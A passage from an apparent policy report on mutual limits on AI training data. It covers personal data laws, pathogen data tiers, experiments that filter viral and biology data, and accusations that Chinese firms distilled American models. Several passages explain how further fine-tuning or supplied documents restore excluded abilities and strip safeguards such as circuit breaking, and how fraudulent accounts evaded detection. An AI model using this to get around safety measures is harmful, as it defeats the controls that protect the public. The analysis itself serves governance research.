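It is also unclear whether GoLaxy trained any model on the personal data. It seems to have kept its Taiwanese data in files and in a knowledge graph, which is a database of linked facts. A program can query the graph to find, for example, politicians who lead anti-China campaigns in a given town. GoLaxy's public platform uses DeepSeek, a general-purpose Chinese model. If its propaganda system also uses DeepSeek, an operator could put a person's profile into the prompt and ask for a message suited to that person, which a mutual ban on training would not prevent.

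*China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) examines another leak, this one about Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells a commercial version of China's internet censorship system. The company's researchers studied how language models could combine intercepted browsing, location histories and social ties to predict what "harmful" people would do next. By 2024 they were complaining about a shortage of chips. They turned back towards knowledge graphs and looked for ways to fine-tune models on the chips they had. Benson and Goldstein credit American export controls with slowing them down. The timing fits, but the documents do not show how well the system would have worked with more chips. A shortage of data does not seem to have been the obstacle.

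### The American rule on bulk data

The American rule, 28 CFR Part 202, took effect in April 2025 and applies to commercial deals that would give certain countries, or people and companies tied to them, access to large amounts of Americans' data. The countries are China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba, according to *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, a guide from CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado. The Justice Department's announcement includes AI and military development among the uses that the rule should prevent (*Justice Department Implements Critical National Security Program to Protect Americans' Sensitive Data*, reposted by Dissent, 2025).

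The rule bans data brokerage outright. Contracts with suppliers, employees and investors are allowed if the American side meets set security requirements. The thresholds count people or devices over twelve months, and they apply even if the seller has removed names or encrypted the data. When a dataset combines several categories, the lowest threshold applies. The rule covers any quantity of data on government personnel and sensitive government locations.

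China has its own export rules, and the numbers are similar enough to compare:

| Data | American rule applies above | Chinese government review applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people | More than 500 people |
| Fingerprints, face scans and other biometrics | 1,000 people | 10,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices | 10,000 people |
| Health records | 10,000 people | 10,000 people |
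| Financial records | 10,000 people | 10,000 people |
| Ordinary identifiers, such as a name linked to a device number | 100,000 people | 1 million people |

The American categories do not include the content of messages. The rule would cover an archive like Unit 8200's only if it also held voice prints, locations or other listed data.

The rule addresses AI in a worked example. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions* (2025), the American subsidiary of a company from one of the six countries trains a chatbot on Americans' health records, then sells access worldwide, including to its parent company. This is illegal if the subsidiary knew, or should have known, that the chatbot could reproduce the records. The example treats passing on the records through the chatbot as the offence, not the training itself, so a chatbot that had learned from the records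 but could not disclose them might be legal to sell.

The department does not seem to have announced a penalty or prosecution under the rule so far. Until 8 July 2025 it gave low priority to civil cases against companies that were trying in good faith to comply, according to Orrick's *DOJ begins enforcement of its Data Security Program* (2025). The maximum civil penalty in May 2026 was $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, according to PolicyRisk's *DOJ Data Security Program*. Law firms were still helping clients prepare in the summer of 2026. Charfoos, Reed and colleagues (2026) alerted companies to coming deadlines in *The Approaching Audit and Certification Deadlines Under the Bulk Data Transfer Rule*, and Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz (2026) advised on regulatory and litigation risk in *Act before the notice arrives*.

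### China's controls on data exports

China controls data exports to every country, while the American rule covers only six. Its Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law, both from 2021, created the system, and regulations issued in March 2024 set most of the thresholds in the table. A company that exceeds them within a calendar year must pass a security assessment by the national internet regulator. Smaller exports usually need a standard contract or a certificate, and the smallest exports of ordinary data need neither. China therefore permits, after review, many transfers that the United States would prohibit.

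The Data Security Law also creates a category of "important data", meaning data that could harm national security, the economy or public health if it leaked. Exporting any amount of it requires an assessment. Ministries and regions decide what belongs in the category, so a foreign company may not know whether its data qualifies until an authority notifies it or publishes a list.

China has separate rules for genetic data. Foreign organisations may not collect human genetic material there, and Chinese institutions must notify the authorities before they share genetic information with foreign partners. Since 2023, sharing the sequenced genomes of more than 500 people has required a security review.

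Both countries' laws would complicate inspections. An American rule restricts access to bulk data by people from countries of concern, which would include a Chinese inspector examining American health records. The rule exempts transfers under international agreements the United States has joined, so a treaty could remove this obstacle. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give stored data to foreign courts or police without approval, and China's data export rules would probably apply to foreign inspectors too.

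### When military training data crosses a border

Export controls on arms and on dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses, can also cover training data. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explained in 2026 how existing control lists apply to such data. Many states take their definitions from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls and includes Russia but not China.

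Under these definitions, training data can count as "technology" if it is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled level of performance. Software can count if it was "specially designed" or modified for such an item. Brockmann suggests looking at how much work has gone into a dataset. By this test, sonar recordings labelled by submarine class for a torpedo's guidance system would probably need a licence. The labels show what the data is for, and the torpedo could not perform as designed without them.

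Export control lists are least likely to cover data such as a population's phone calls. Language models learn from huge quantities of unlabelled text, so the files need not show a military purpose, and no listed weapon depends on them. Information in the public domain is also generally exempt. States can still use "catch-all" rules to control unlisted data if it is destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. China and Russia are not under such an embargo, though individual governments may apply stricter rules.

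Even when a transfer requires a licence, officials may never notice it. A dataset crosses a border as a download, and SIPRI notes that authorities depend on audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. Some researchers may not realise that they are exporters.

### What these laws leave open

All of these laws are forms of data denial, so each leaves its own government free to train on whatever it has. The American rule exempts the official business of the US government. China's Personal Information Protection Law applies to state bodies, but it lets them process data they need for their legal duties, which include state security. An American agency could train a model on millions of Chinese medical records without breaking the American rule, and a Chinese agency could do the same with American records without breaching China's export controls.

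These laws also cannot do anything about data that has already been stolen. According to The Diplomat's *Mass Data Leaks Sound Alarm About Taiwan's Cybersecurity* (2023), in late 2022 someone offered 23.57 million records, apparently stolen from Taiwan's household registration office, for sale on a hacking forum. That is close to the number attributed to GoLaxy, but both figures are roughly the population of Taiwan, and no published evidence connects the two. American officials also blame China for the theft of federal personnel files in 2015. Whoever holds such files can train AI systems on them without having to buy the data.

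Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, reports that 33 data brokers told California they had sold data to, or shared it with, governments or businesses tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in 2025. The brokers did not necessarily break the federal rule, since some deals may have come before it took effect in April or involved too little data to be covered. Personal data from China is also sold. The Department of Justice cites researchers who found black-market services that pay insiders at Chinese companies for access to people's call records, bank accounts and hotel bookings.

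### A mutual clause in plain words

A clause that closed these gaps would have to govern what each state does with data, however it got it. It might read:

> Neither state will train a covered AI model on bulk personal data about people who live in the other state, however the data was obtained and even if names have been removed. Covered models are frontier models and any model made for armed forces or intelligence services. Personal data means private messages and calls, and records of location, health, finances, genes and physical features. Data is bulk if it concerns more than 10,000 people, or more than 100 for genomes, counted across all of a state's covered models. Neither state will give such data to anyone else for training. Each will declare any existing model trained on such data and retire it within two years. Posts that people have made public are exempt.

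The exemption for public posts is hard to avoid. Developers train frontier models on text from the open web, which includes posts by millions of people in both countries. Without the exemption, practically every such model would violate the agreement. But GoLaxy says it relies mainly on open-source data, so under the exemption it could keep profiling people from their public posts and even train models on those posts.

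Suppose, for example, that a messaging app's users include many families split between the United States and China, and that both governments obtain a copy of its 50 million conversations. Of these, 30 million are between people in the United States, 15 million are between people in China, and 5 million are between people in one country and people in the other.

A conversation between a mother in Beijing and her son in Los Angeles is about a resident of each country, so neither government may train on it. Deleting only one person's messages would not help much, because the other person's messages still describe them both. The American government may therefore use 30 million conversations, and the Chinese government may use 15 million.

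The clause protects residents rather than citizens because an app's records usually show where a phone is but not its owner's citizenship. The American rule similarly treats Chinese citizens in the United States as US persons. If the clause protected citizens instead, each agency would have to investigate millions of users to find out whose data it must exclude, which would itself intrude on their privacy. Some people are still hard to classify by residence, such as tourists and students who go home for the summer.

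Suppose that the Chinese agency tries to comply, and that its software catches 98 per cent of the 35 million conversations it must remove. The other 700,000 stay in, making up about 4.5 per cent of what is left. They almost certainly involve more than 10,000 people in the United States, so the agency has broken the clause by accident. Negotiators would have to allow for some error, perhaps 5 per cent. A dishonest agency could then use the allowance to keep the conversations of government employees and their families, which are far more useful to it than 700,000 chosen at random. The clause would need a limit on the error rate and a rule against choosing which errors to keep.

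Sampling works better for personal data than for a small secret archive. In a random sample of 1,000 conversations from the Chinese training set, an inspector would expect to find about 45 that should not be there. But American inspectors would then be reading the private messages of people in China, much the same intrusion the agreement is meant to prevent. Software in a secure enclave could do the counting and report only the total. The total would be reliable only if the agency handed over the whole training set and the location records were genuine.

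### Privacy and the objections of intelligence services

The privacy argument for such a clause is that people have almost no protection against a foreign government. They cannot vote it out and can rarely sue it, and their own government is usually the only body that can bargain for them. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the Israeli model was trained on highly personal information from people under no suspicion and might later cast suspicion on them. Benson and Goldstein note that even a system that often guesses wrong can lead a state to punish harmless people and make everyone else afraid.

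However, the clause would not help the people in the greatest danger. A state has far more power over people under its control than over a rival's citizens, and the clause would let it train freely on the data of people it controls. Geedge's researchers, for example, were working on surveillance of the Chinese public. Palestinians under Israeli military rule have no government with comparable models to give up in exchange. To protect such people, each state would have to make a promise about everyone it monitors, and a rival has less reason to demand that promise or use its bargaining power to enforce it.

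Intelligence services have strong reasons to refuse such restrictions. Collecting foreigners' communications is their ordinary work, and they gather more than people can read, so they need models to transcribe, translate and sort it. The Israeli case suggests those models work better when they are trained on the kind of speech they will process. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official now at the University of Oxford, told +972 Magazine that such tools might detect threats analysts would miss, though they might also draw false connections. An agency that gave up these tools would worry about being blamed for the next attack.

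Inspection is also a problem, as it is with stolen command data, because the rival could use what an agency disclosed to work out which of the rival's own networks were no longer secure. Few agencies would accept that in return for a promise the rival's agencies could secretly break.

Negotiators could exempt models that only transcribe or translate, but the same model can often do both and also profile people. Limiting the clause to health and genetic records is more promising. These records contribute little to translation and are mostly absent from the open web, and an intelligence agency could still read a particular official's medical file. Agencies would therefore give up less, and the public would get protection for the records that are hardest to change. Medical researchers would need an exemption for data that patients had agreed to share across borders, and the two states would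 have to agree on what counts as consent.

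## Pathogen data and the experiments on leaving it out

Pathogen data covers the genetic sequences of viruses and other germs, the structures of their proteins, and laboratory records of how they infect and spread. Researchers have drafted a more detailed restriction for it than for any other kind of training data. They have also compared models trained with and without pathogen data. Nobody has publicly done this for nuclear command data or intercepted personal data.

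Most of the concern is about specialised biological models rather than chatbots. These models work much like language models, but developers train them on DNA or on proteins, whose building blocks a program can treat as letters. Scientists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, or to design new proteins for medicines. A model that could do the same for viruses might help someone make a virus spread more easily among people. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) expects biological AI tools to keep relying on methods that learn from large datasets, so controlling the datasets is one way to control the tools.

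### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

At a conference for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting on the risks of genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data to keep AI from helping anyone develop biological weapons. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) turned that idea into a scale of five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs).

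| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who gets access | Controls added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Users with a managed account | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual activity |
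| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or evade detection | Users with a verified identity | Hardware keys, watermarks in the data |
| BDL-3 | What makes human viruses transmissible, virulent or resistant to immunity and medicines | Users with approval for a specific purpose | Secure research environments, decoy records |
| BDL-4 | What makes altered variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural ones | Users who pass advance screening | Facial recognition, full records of provenance |

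The level of a piece of data depends on what a model could learn from it, so data about one virus can fall into several levels. The genome alone belongs in BDL-1. Measurements that link differences in the genome to the severity of disease in people belong in BDL-3, and a record of changes that made a potential pandemic virus more transmissible than its natural form belongs in BDL-4. The names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated.

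The strictest controls apply to functional data, which shows what a virus does as well as how it is built. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that cells and organisms are too complex for a model to reliably predict a virus's behaviour from its genome alone. Functional data is also expensive to produce, so few laboratories make it. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the proposal, guessed in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* that about 99 per cent of biological data would stay open and that the top levels would affect a few dozen laboratories at most. Pannu added that nobody tracks these datasets comprehensively and work in private companies is especially hard to see.

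In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. OpenSAFELY, a British system for health records, already works this way, though not for training large AI models. If a scientist trains a model on high-hazard data inside such an environment, the model's weights have to stay there too. Otherwise, anyone who obtained the model would have much of what the controls were meant to protect. Some other controls are less mature. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks may not survive editing of the data, and that hiding data from researchers throughout their work may be impossible.

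The framework applies only to new data. Decades of viral genomes are already online and cannot be recalled. For new data, a scientist would classify an experiment before starting it, and a review committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules and review the most worrying experiments itself, and scientists could appeal. The rules would bind private companies as well as government-funded laboratories, unlike much American research oversight. In a companion article in Science, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) ask governments to reassess the restrictions regularly and keep them narrow.

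### From a national rule to a mutual one

The framework is a national system of managed access, under which approved scientists could still train models on BDL-4 data. It would become a mutual data restriction only if each state promised to run such a system and to bar everyone under its jurisdiction from training on the data outside that system. Bloomfield and colleagues say the framework can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Otherwise, research could move to the country with the weakest rules, and its results could spread from there.

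Pannu thinks both the United States and China would benefit from data controls. A pandemic virus is a poor weapon for a state because it cannot be aimed, and a government would have trouble hiding that it had vaccinated its own population in advance. On this view, the main danger comes from terrorist groups and lone individuals. Each government would therefore want the other to restrict its data, and inspectors could check much of that by reviewing who has access to a repository and reading its logs.

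This is much easier than proving that a military model never trained on a secret archive, but it would not reveal a secret state weapons programme like the Soviet Union's. *The time window before biological AI spreads* adds that outsiders cannot easily judge what a model trained on state-controlled data can do.

The burden would also be uneven, because researchers in the United States generate most of the data in the higher levels, according to the episode summary for Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, a Lawfare podcast. American laboratories would therefore do most of the paperwork, while foreign scientists would lose open access to American results. Unless those scientists could apply for access on fair terms, their governments might reasonably see the system as a way to deny them data.

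### Would the controls have slowed the response to COVID-19?

A blog post from the University of Virginia, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), applies the proposal to the start of the pandemic. Researchers published the first genome of the virus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories were studying how its spike protein attaches to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using the results to choose vaccine candidates. The World Health Organization did not declare a pandemic until March. Much of this research linked the virus's genes to its behaviour, so it might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

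To address this problem, the proposal would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. In *Science*, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that expert panels could grant such exceptions. The blogger admires the framework but doubts that a panel could act in time. In January 2020 nobody knew how far the virus would spread, and the panel might not have met yet. A delay of a few weeks could have held up vaccines, diagnostic tests and forecasts of the epidemic.

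The genome would have been BDL-1 data, available to any legitimate researcher with an account, and vaccine companies could get approval for the higher levels before an outbreak begins. But Pannu's description of the vaccine work shows a gap in the exemption. Scientists knew the spike protein was important from earlier research on the first SARS virus, which was not causing an outbreak in 2020. An exemption limited to the new virus would not have released restricted data about its relatives.

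Under a treaty, a state could also abuse the exemption by exaggerating an outbreak to train models freely. After the outbreak ended, those models would retain what they had learned. One solution would be to open the data automatically when an outbreak meets certain public health criteria, but require any model trained on it to stay inside a secure environment.

### Two biological models without viral data

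The first evidence that leaving out pathogen data works came from developers who wanted to release their models openly without spreading the ability to design viruses. According to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company trained the open version of its protein model ESM3 on 2.78 billion natural proteins, after removing data related to viruses along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. The company could compare models trained with and without the excluded data, and Bloomfield and colleagues report that leaving it out noticeably reduced performance on tests involving viruses.

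*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a larger experiment. The bigger of the two Evo 2 models has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. The developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. The model's perplexity, a score that rises as a model gets worse at predicting a sequence, was high for the excluded viruses. Its predictions also did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins from human viruses. Pannu, who worked on the project, described the model's performance in this area as "effectively random".

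The result is less conclusive than the one for ESM3, because the developers did not train a second Evo 2 with the viruses included. Some or all of the failure could therefore have other causes, such as viral proteins being hard for this kind of model even with the data.

### Language models trained without hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, they removed documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons.

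A program first flagged documents containing at least two words from a list of suspect terms. In the stricter version, the researchers removed every flagged document, which was 8.4 per cent of those in the main training phase and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final phase. In the milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents from the final phase and kept those it classified as harmless, which cut the share removed from that phase to about 5 per cent. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

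To measure the effect without using dangerous information, the researchers asked harmless questions on related subjects. They discarded many questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because choosing the longest option gave the right answer 46 per cent of the time on the original test. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one. When the researchers hid the options and measured the probability each model assigned to each answer, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on general knowledge and reasoning.

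The researchers then tried to undo the exclusion by training the models further on the missing kind of text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted much longer, in tests that ran to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore any of the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly weakened circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject.

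Resistance on this scale would hinder an amateur but hardly a state. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly one eight-hundredth of the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think getting good data may be the greater obstacle. The makers of the texts and test questions used in the study reported spending over $200,000 on them, and truly hazardous material could require rarer expertise.

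The models are small by current standards, and they answered test questions rather than carrying out laboratory work. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that exclusion may not work for every kind of behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that exclusion works for precise knowledge, which comes from relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to obey harmful requests.

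### Supplying the missing data at run time

A model that has not learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models lacked much of the relevant knowledge but performed well when the researchers put the right summary into the prompt. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied text.

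This weakness may matter less if the model's user could find and read the same document without help. It matters more for a state with a large private archive to search, such as Unit 8200's store of intercepted calls.

O'Brien and colleagues also say a company could benefit from leaving hazardous knowledge out of its model and keeping it in a separate database that only trusted users can connect to. Two states could do the same with their own models, and would not have to retrain them each time the list of trusted users changed. An inspector would still need to know that nobody had copied the database.

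Biological patterns may be harder to supply this way than written facts, because a protein model learns them from millions of examples and may be unable to look them up. But some newer protein models retrieve related sequences while they run, so excluding pathogen data from their training may be less effective.

### Protein models at five sizes

The most recent and most informative experiment is reported in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, a common protein model, and about 315 billion training tokens for each. At each size, they compared a model trained on all the data with one or more trained on filtered data. The widest filter removed all viral proteins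 and their close relatives, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. At 3 billion parameters, they used only the widest filter.

The models had to fill in hidden parts of a protein, predict the effects of mutations and identify which parts touch when the protein folds. Models trained without the pathogen data did worse at these tasks on viral proteins, and the gap was wider for larger models.

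The researchers scored each model by how closely its ranking of mutations matched laboratory results, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Leaving out the data lowered the average score on viral proteins by 0.07 at 650 million parameters and by 0.12 at 3 billion. The effect was not statistically significant in the smaller models.

Leaving out the viral data lowered larger models' scores on viral proteins more, because larger models gained more from that data. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.20 with the viral data and by only 0.07 without it. On other proteins, the score rose by 0.23 either way. Exclusion therefore removed about two-thirds of the benefit of using a larger model for viral proteins, and almost none for other proteins. Maiwald and colleagues note that two other groups have found the same trend in language models,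 the larger of which had 5 billion parameters.

A narrow exclusion achieved much of the effect of a broad one. In the 650-million-parameter model, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest but did only 1.6 times as much damage to the model's ability to fill in viral proteins. The damage was mostly confined to the virus families that were removed. Both findings support narrow data controls, because they suggest that a model cannot easily make up for missing data on one family by learning from others.

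The effect of exclusion varied widely between viruses, which the averages don't show. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for more than three-quarters of the largest model's decline at filling in proteins. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that exclusion had made the model's predictions about mutations worse. The change was close to zero for some other families. Excluding a family of viruses under a treaty could therefore have very little effect on a model's abilities.

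Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models further on the excluded proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones. The table shows how much computing the slowest reported recovery took at each model size. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations. The study gives the dollar cost for the largest model, and the other costs are calculated from the same price and speed.

| Parameters | Computing to restore performance | Approximate cost |
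|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 exaFLOP | Under 15 cents |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOP | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOP | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 exaFLOP | $47 to $79 |

The cost rises with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. But even a thousand times the cost for the largest model in the study would be under $80,000, which would not deter a government.

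These costs leave out the work of finding and preparing the data. That omission mattered little in the study because most viral protein sequences are public, but it could matter a lot for unpublished laboratory measurements. Further training on permitted data also restored part of the lost ability to predict mutations, so excluding the data would lose some of its effect even if no one could obtain what was excluded.

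The study has other limits. The researchers trained each model only once, used a single design that is relatively weak on viruses, and stopped training earlier than ESM-2's developers did. The harm to performance from leaving out data was still growing when they stopped, so longer training might have increased it. They measured how well the models predicted viral proteins, and nobody has yet worked out what a change in these scores means for the risk of someone making a dangerous virus.

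### How well the experiments match the proposal

The experiments with ESM3, Evo 2 and the ESM-2 models removed sequences, which belong mainly in BDL-1. The proposal's strictest controls apply to functional data in BDL-3 and BDL-4, and none of these experiments compared models trained with and without functional data. The case for the top levels therefore rests more on biological reasoning than on measurement. Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels hypotheses and point out that several models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will replicate. If larger models can learn enough from public genomes, restricting functional data will achieve less than Bloomfield and colleagues hope.

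A data control could still keep functional data scarce, however, because new functional data has to come from experiments that laboratories have yet to perform. By contrast, anyone can already download the sequences that Maiwald and colleagues used to restore their models. The most useful next experiment would be to train models with and without functional data on harmless viruses, such as those that infect bacteria, and compare the results.

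### Openly released models

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the model further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Brixi and colleagues released Evo 2's weights, code and training data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that some of their own group later trained it on human viruses, and that it then did better on tests involving such viruses. Nobody can tell how much of the missing ability came back, because there is no version of Evo 2 that was trained on these viruses from the start.

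Pannu made the same point in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*. Some developers voluntarily leave out viral data, but other people can train the released models on it as long as it remains on the open web. Bloomfield and colleagues present it as a benefit of their system that controlling the data would make open release less worrying. Biologists rely heavily on shared models, so it may be easier to persuade them to restrict a small amount of data than to stop sharing models altogether.

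The alternative is to control access to the models. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), from the same University of Virginia blog, describes a plan by NTI, an American security organisation, to match checks on users to the risk of each biological tool. Developers could let people use a risky model through an online service without giving them the weights. The blog's author doubts that academics will cooperate, because universities have only recently begun to reward staff for releasing open software, and few would give similar credit for running a restricted service. The service would also cost money to maintain.

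If a model is openly released, a state could train it on banned data without breaching a treaty, unless the ban covered further training of models that someone else had built. Suppose a company in one state trains a model without the banned data and publishes it. The other state's military then downloads the model and trains it further on that data. The company has told the truth about its own training, and the military never carried out a large training run.

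### What a ban would have to cover

A treaty that banned the data only from pretraining would therefore be weak. The largest model in the study by Maiwald and colleagues took about

6 × 3 × 10⁹ × 3.15 × 10¹¹ = 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP

to pretrain, and restoring its performance on viruses took at most 0.4 per cent as much. Eight H100 chips could do it in under three hours. Inspectors could confirm in the morning that a model lacked the banned data, and its owner could train it on that data by the afternoon. This is why a data clause has to count every later round of training, however small.

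A threshold of computing power is also a poor guide to which biological models a treaty should cover. Even the pretraining run above falls below the level at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring. By the same rule of thumb, training the larger Evo 2 took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Their draft would prohibit a run of that size, even though Evo 2's developers left the most worrying viruses out of its training data. A clause on pathogen data would do better to cover any model designed for biological sequences, whatever its size, and any general-purpose model above a threshold.

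Access to the data would need as much attention as training. Each state could require its laboratories to place new BDL-3 and BDL-4 data in secure environments as soon as they produce it. It could let the other state's scientists apply to use the data there, and require any resulting model to stay in the same environment. This would make the data harder for everyone else to get, but it would not stop a government from misusing data it already held. For sequences already public, a training ban would do little except keep the ability out of models whose owners chose to comply.

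Two states could also make the exclusion rule easier to check by agreeing on a public list of terms, as in the stricter filter that O'Brien and colleagues used. Inspectors' software could search for those terms without judging whether each document was dangerous. The list would also catch many harmless documents, but removing them seems to have reduced the general ability of O'Brien and colleagues' models only slightly. A dishonest developer could still get around the list by rewording the documents.

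### How far the results carry over to nuclear and personal data

Nobody has published a comparable experiment on nuclear command data or on a population's intercepted communications, so any conclusion about them is partly guesswork. The results apply best to precise facts that appear in few places. A model that had never trained on a state's launch procedures would probably lack that information, just as the filtered language models lacked the biology in the documents left out of their training.

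Warning sensors are a less certain case. Protein models learned little about one family of viruses from data on others, which suggests that a warning model might do badly on a type of missile missing from its training data. But all missiles obey the same physics, and engineers can simulate their flight far more reliably than biologists can simulate an infection. A warning model might learn much more about the missing type from simulations than the protein models could learn from other viruses. A tendency to recommend escalation in a crisis is closer to the general tendencies that O'Brien and colleagues think excluding data cannot remove, and a model could pick it up from ordinary history books.

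Excluding personal data from training would probably keep a model from memorising individual medical files, but an agency could look those up anyway. Excluding recordings of a spoken dialect that hardly appears online would matter more. Researchers could test this without intercepting calls by recording volunteers who speak such a dialect and training two otherwise identical models, one with the recordings and one without. They could then measure how much more training the second model needs to catch up.

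The biggest difference is who holds the data. Controls on pathogen data can work against people who do not have it, since getting it may cost them far more than the computing. A government that already holds command records or intercepted calls has to pay only for the computing.

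## Copied model outputs and synthetic data

A developer can obey a ban on training with certain files and still build a model that has learned much of what they contain. If an older model was trained on the files, the developer can train a new one on its answers. The developer can also use a program to translate or paraphrase the files until no original sentence remains, then train on the result. Another method is to tune a simulator to match the files and train on its output, which is a form of synthetic data (data generated by a program). A model may also be able to infer some of the same facts from sources the agreement permits.

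Nobody has published a case of a state training AI on copied model outputs or synthetic data derived from nuclear or intelligence records. The best evidence comes from a commercial dispute over distillation, in which American AI companies accuse Chinese ones of training on their models' outputs.

### How distillation works

A developer sends many prompts to an existing model, the teacher, and saves the answers. The developer then discards the poor answers and fine-tunes a new model, the student, to answer in the same way. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights or training data.

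What the student model learns depends on the prompts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the Chinese company DeepSeek asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to write out the reasoning behind finished answers step by step. A student trained on such text can imitate the reasoning as well as the answers. DeepSeek also allegedly had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, so that Claude's grades could guide another model's training.

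AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, notes that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do. It also describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a second OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A search of that training set for o1's original wording would miss the translations.

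### The allegations against Chinese developers

The dispute became prominent in 2025, after DeepSeek released a cheap model that could compete with American ones. David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Michigan Public (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI told members of a congressional committee that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil American models, according to Defense One (2026). That month, Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

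Anthropic made the most detailed accusation. In February it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had gained access through resellers. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

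In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models (quoted in Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports 28.8 million interactions through 25,000 accounts over six weeks. Each account averaged only about 27 interactions a day, so a single account might look like an ordinary busy customer. In the February cases, Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts, such as repetitive prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

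Anthropic says it traced the requests through internet addresses and other technical data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. If accurate, this is good evidence of who sent the requests but weaker evidence of training, because Anthropic could not see what the companies did with the outputs. The case against MiniMax is somewhat stronger because the timing of the requests matched the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

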